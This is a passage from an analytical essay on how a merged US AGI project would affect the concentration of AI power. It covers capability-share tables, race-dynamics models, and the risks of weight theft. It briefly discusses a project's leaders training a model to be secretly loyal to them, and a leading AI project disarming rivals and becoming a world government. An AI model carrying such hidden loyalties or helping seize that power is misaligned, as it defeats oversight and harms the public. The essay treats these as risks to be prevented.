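| US merger absorbs the ally | 80% | 2 × 10% | None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| US merger, ally stays the same | 75% | 2 × 10% | 5% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2 |
| US merger, excluded ally grows | 65% | 2 × 10% | 15% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3 |
| US merger, excluded ally shrinks | 79% | 2 × 10% | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
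| US and Chinese mergers, ally stays the same | 75% | 20% | 5% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2 |
| US and Chinese mergers, excluded ally grows | 65% | 20% | 15% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3 |
| US and Chinese mergers, China gains | 65% | 30% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |
| US merger goes badly | 60% | 2 × 15% | 10% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3 |

Counted by company, the merger reduces the effective number of actors in every row. The same would happen with any other shares, because a US merger leaves at most four actors and the effective number can't exceed the actual number. Only many new allied companies could bring it back to 4.8.

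Counted by state, a US merger doesn't change the distribution of AI power if each country keeps its share, because the US already had 75%. If people and money leave the American program for the ally, the number of states with at least 10% rises from two to three. If the ally loses its chips and shrinks to 1%, the outcome is nearly the same as if it were absorbed.

### When exclusion fails to create a third pole

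To raise N by state noticeably, the ally would have to take share mostly from the United States. If the ally grew to 15% at the expense of the Chinese labs, N would stay at 1.7, because the American share would still be 75%. With China fixed at 20%, the ally would need nearly 14% of world capability to raise N to two.

The 10% threshold is also arbitrary. An actor might need at least a quarter of the leader's capability to train competitive models. An ally with 15% would then fall slightly short, since it would have 23% as much as a US program with 65%.

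A share of 15% would be hard to reach, since Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can get close to American spending. Even Leicht's $500 billion lab would have about a quarter of the computing power of the US project that Berg and Ho describe. The excluded ally that grows in the example is about as large relative to the US, so the optimistic rows assume something like the most expensive allied plan so far.

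Merging two Chinese labs with 10% each makes little difference if China's total stays at 20%, because squaring gives small shares little weight. A merger would matter more if pooling chips made the merged lab stronger than the two were separately. In the row where China reaches 30%, N by state rises to 1.9 without any help from allies.

The first few rows also assume that the American program is exactly as capable as its member labs combined. Pooled compute could make it stronger, but bureaucracy and lost competition could make it weaker. In the last row, the merger goes badly and N by state rises to 2.2, higher than in any row where it goes well. An ally that wants more centers of power might gain more from American mistakes than from its own spending.

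### What the index leaves out

The formula needs a measure of capability, and the obvious choices give very different results. Using Artificial Analysis test scores as shares would make Mistral look almost half as powerful as Anthropic, while using computing power would make it look tiny by comparison.

Another problem is that an ally with 15% of world capability might depend on American chips for all of it. Akimitsu reports that a single company supplies about 86% of specialised AI chips, so the effective number of suppliers can't be more than 1.4. An excluded ally that couldn't buy the next generation of chips would not remain a center of AI power for long. The US in turn depends on Dutch lithography machines, but losing access to them would take longer to hurt it.

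The index also doesn't measure veto power within a joint project. Its value is 1.5 when the ally is absorbed, whether the ally has no say or can block the release of any model. The consent clause of 1943 gave Britain a similar veto over the use of the atomic bomb. If several partners hold strong vetoes, the joint project is still a single center of power, but each of those partners can stop it from acting.

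Finally, N describes a single moment, but a lead can compound. Suppose the US program triples its capability every year while China and the ally double theirs. If their shares of total capability start at 65%, 20% and 15%, the US share passes 80% after two years and the ally's falls to about 8%. N by state drops from 2.1 to 1.5, and the ally is no longer a third pole even though it is four times as capable as when it started.

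Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case of compounding. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build superintelligence could become a de facto world government. It might automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. The essay calls these examples speculative, and nobody knows how fast AI would improve at that stage. If the leader did advance that quickly, an ally's 15% share would matter only briefly, before the leader pulled away.

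### Hadshar and Davidson on a single Western project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson guess that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure, and they call the work a rough research note. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

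They argue that a merger would concentrate power in three ways. First, the project would have more resources than any lab has now, and no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Second, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly doesn't need to sell its best model to keep customers. Third, the project would be more closely tied to the US government, because a president can work closely with one lab more easily than with five.

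Together these changes would make a coup easier. The people running the project could keep the best model for themselves and perhaps train it to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would know enough to catch them.

A single project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or a legal ban on political lobbying by the project. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than real competition, because a government can drop a policy, while a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival. They had seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

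The paper uses "Western" mostly to mean American, partly because most of Google DeepMind's data centers are in the United States. It accepts that having Western projects in several countries would strengthen the arguments both for and against a merger. A merger would do more good because a race is harder to regulate across borders, but it would also eliminate more independent centers of power.

### How each allied fate affects concentration

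Absorbing Google DeepMind's London staff would barely change who controls frontier AI, because Alphabet already controls the lab. Absorbing Mistral or Cohere would remove an alternative supplier and a group of experts who don't answer to an American company. The loss would be small today because their models are weak, but those experts could still help spot wrongdoing. Finding a hidden loyalty in a model requires skill and access to the model, but it may not require a frontier lab. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models without building any.

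If allies joined with real voting power, checks inside the project would replace some of the outside competition. Forethought favors a project run by several democracies for this reason. It argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people matters far more than extending the coalition to all 8 billion, because the first step increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold and the second only 80-fold.

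But a coalition of the US and its allies would also be harder for outsiders to restrain than a US-only project. Countries left out of an American project might still threaten war, or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment, until it shared the model weights. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have more military power and the whole chip supply chain. By joining, the allies would give up their leverage as outsiders in exchange for votes in the coalition, which would be a bad trade if Washington could later ignore the votes.

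Allies that only rented the program's models would do little to balance its power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a stronger form of access, in which the leading project would have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. They propose this for competing AGI projects, but an allied lab could benefit too. The lab would hold the weights on its own machines, where Washington couldn't switch them off, and the rule would limit how far the lab could fall behind for as long as the rule stayed in force.

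AI power would be least concentrated if the US excluded an ally from the program and the ally's own AI industry grew. Brazil or India could then buy AI from the ally instead of from the US or China, and the ally's researchers could judge American safety claims against their own work. The ally would be worst off if it were excluded and its AI industry shrank. There would be about as few centers of AI power as if the US program had absorbed the ally's labs, and the ally would have no vote, no staff inside the program and access only to older models.

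### Would more poles race harder?

Supporters of a merger can reply that several independent centers of AI power would pressure each other to neglect safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind faster rivals, and notes that governments increasingly see AI as a strategic contest too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how the number of labs affects this pressure. In the model, each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that would ruin every lab. Each lab counts only its own share of that risk. It will accept another month of delay only if the month cuts the total risk of catastrophe, measured as cumulative hazard, by at least this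 amount:

nr + κ(n − 1)π

Here n is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so those probabilities are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. In the model, the labs are also equally strong and all in one country, and adding a lab doesn't change the others' compute. A small allied lab would put much less pressure on an American program than an equal rival would.

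With only one lab in the world, the formula reduces to r, which is 0.25% in Gan's example. An industry under a common rule has the same threshold, and its probability of catastrophe is about 6%. This supports a single global project, but after a US merger the program would still compete with China.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the race with China. A bigger American lead would give Washington more time to pause and work on safety. But China might respond by merging its own labs, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal the model. If US leaders had justified the program as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson also think regulation could limit the race between separate Western labs, and that competition sometimes improves safety because labs examine each other's models.

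In the invented example, absorption gives the US four times China's capability, while the growth of an excluded ally cuts the lead to 3.25 times. The ally's growth would spread power the most, but it would also leave the US less room to slow down. The ally might solve this problem by agreeing to coordinate its pace with the US, but the US would have just excluded it.

The excluded ally might take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Politicians who had promised voters an independent frontier model would feel similar pressure, although a government lab with billions of dollars at stake may not behave like people in an experiment.

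*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, but that adding a cautious public project can sometimes help. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful. A taxpayer-funded lab in an allied country could serve as that project.

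Gan is less hopeful about what restraint by one lab would achieve. If one of three equal labs slowed almost to a stop, its rivals would cut the share of compute they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, barely a quarter of the reduction from a rule binding all three. An ally with 15% of world capability would presumably have even less influence.

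Two centers of AI power might find it easier than three to agree on a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can race or pause at any time. When neither is ahead, they can both pause as long as their technology isn't too far beyond what is safe. Gan adds, in a summary of the paper, that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to keep up, which is a problem for secret national programs. In an allied project, the partners would have to tell each other when a big training run would start and how much compute it would use. Belfield suggests that they could pass some of that information, and edited safety test results, to China without giving away the technology.

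### Theft and accidents

More centers of AI power also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 27%. A single project would be safer on this measure unless its risk rose above 27%.

A merger might make the US model either harder or easier to steal. A merged project would have more money for security and more help from US intelligence agencies, but its model would also be the most valuable one to steal, so Hadshar and Davidson expect heavier and earlier attacks. They add that a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. They can't say whether the stronger security would outweigh these added risks, and they think the US government could require strong security at several separate labs.

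An ally excluded from the US project would add to the risk of theft only if it had secret frontier weights, at which point it would also become a real center of AI power. Mistral Large 4 doesn't add to this risk, because anyone can download its weights. Letting allies into a joint project could also make the project's secrets harder to keep, as Forethought acknowledges.

The same arithmetic applies to the risk of losing control of an AI. If each pole accepted a 10% risk of disaster to keep up, two poles would together face a 19% risk and three would face 27%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares several powers taking such risks to "global Russian roulette". The comparison is fair if every pole is strong enough to cause a global catastrophe. A third pole well behind the frontier would add less risk, though it would do less to balance American power.

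Excluded countries may also react dangerously without becoming centers of AI power themselves. According to Forethought, if they expected the first AGI project to turn into a world government, they might steal its weights, skimp on safety to catch up, or even attack its data centers. Britain or Canada would be very unlikely to attack a US data center, but allied spying on the program is more plausible.
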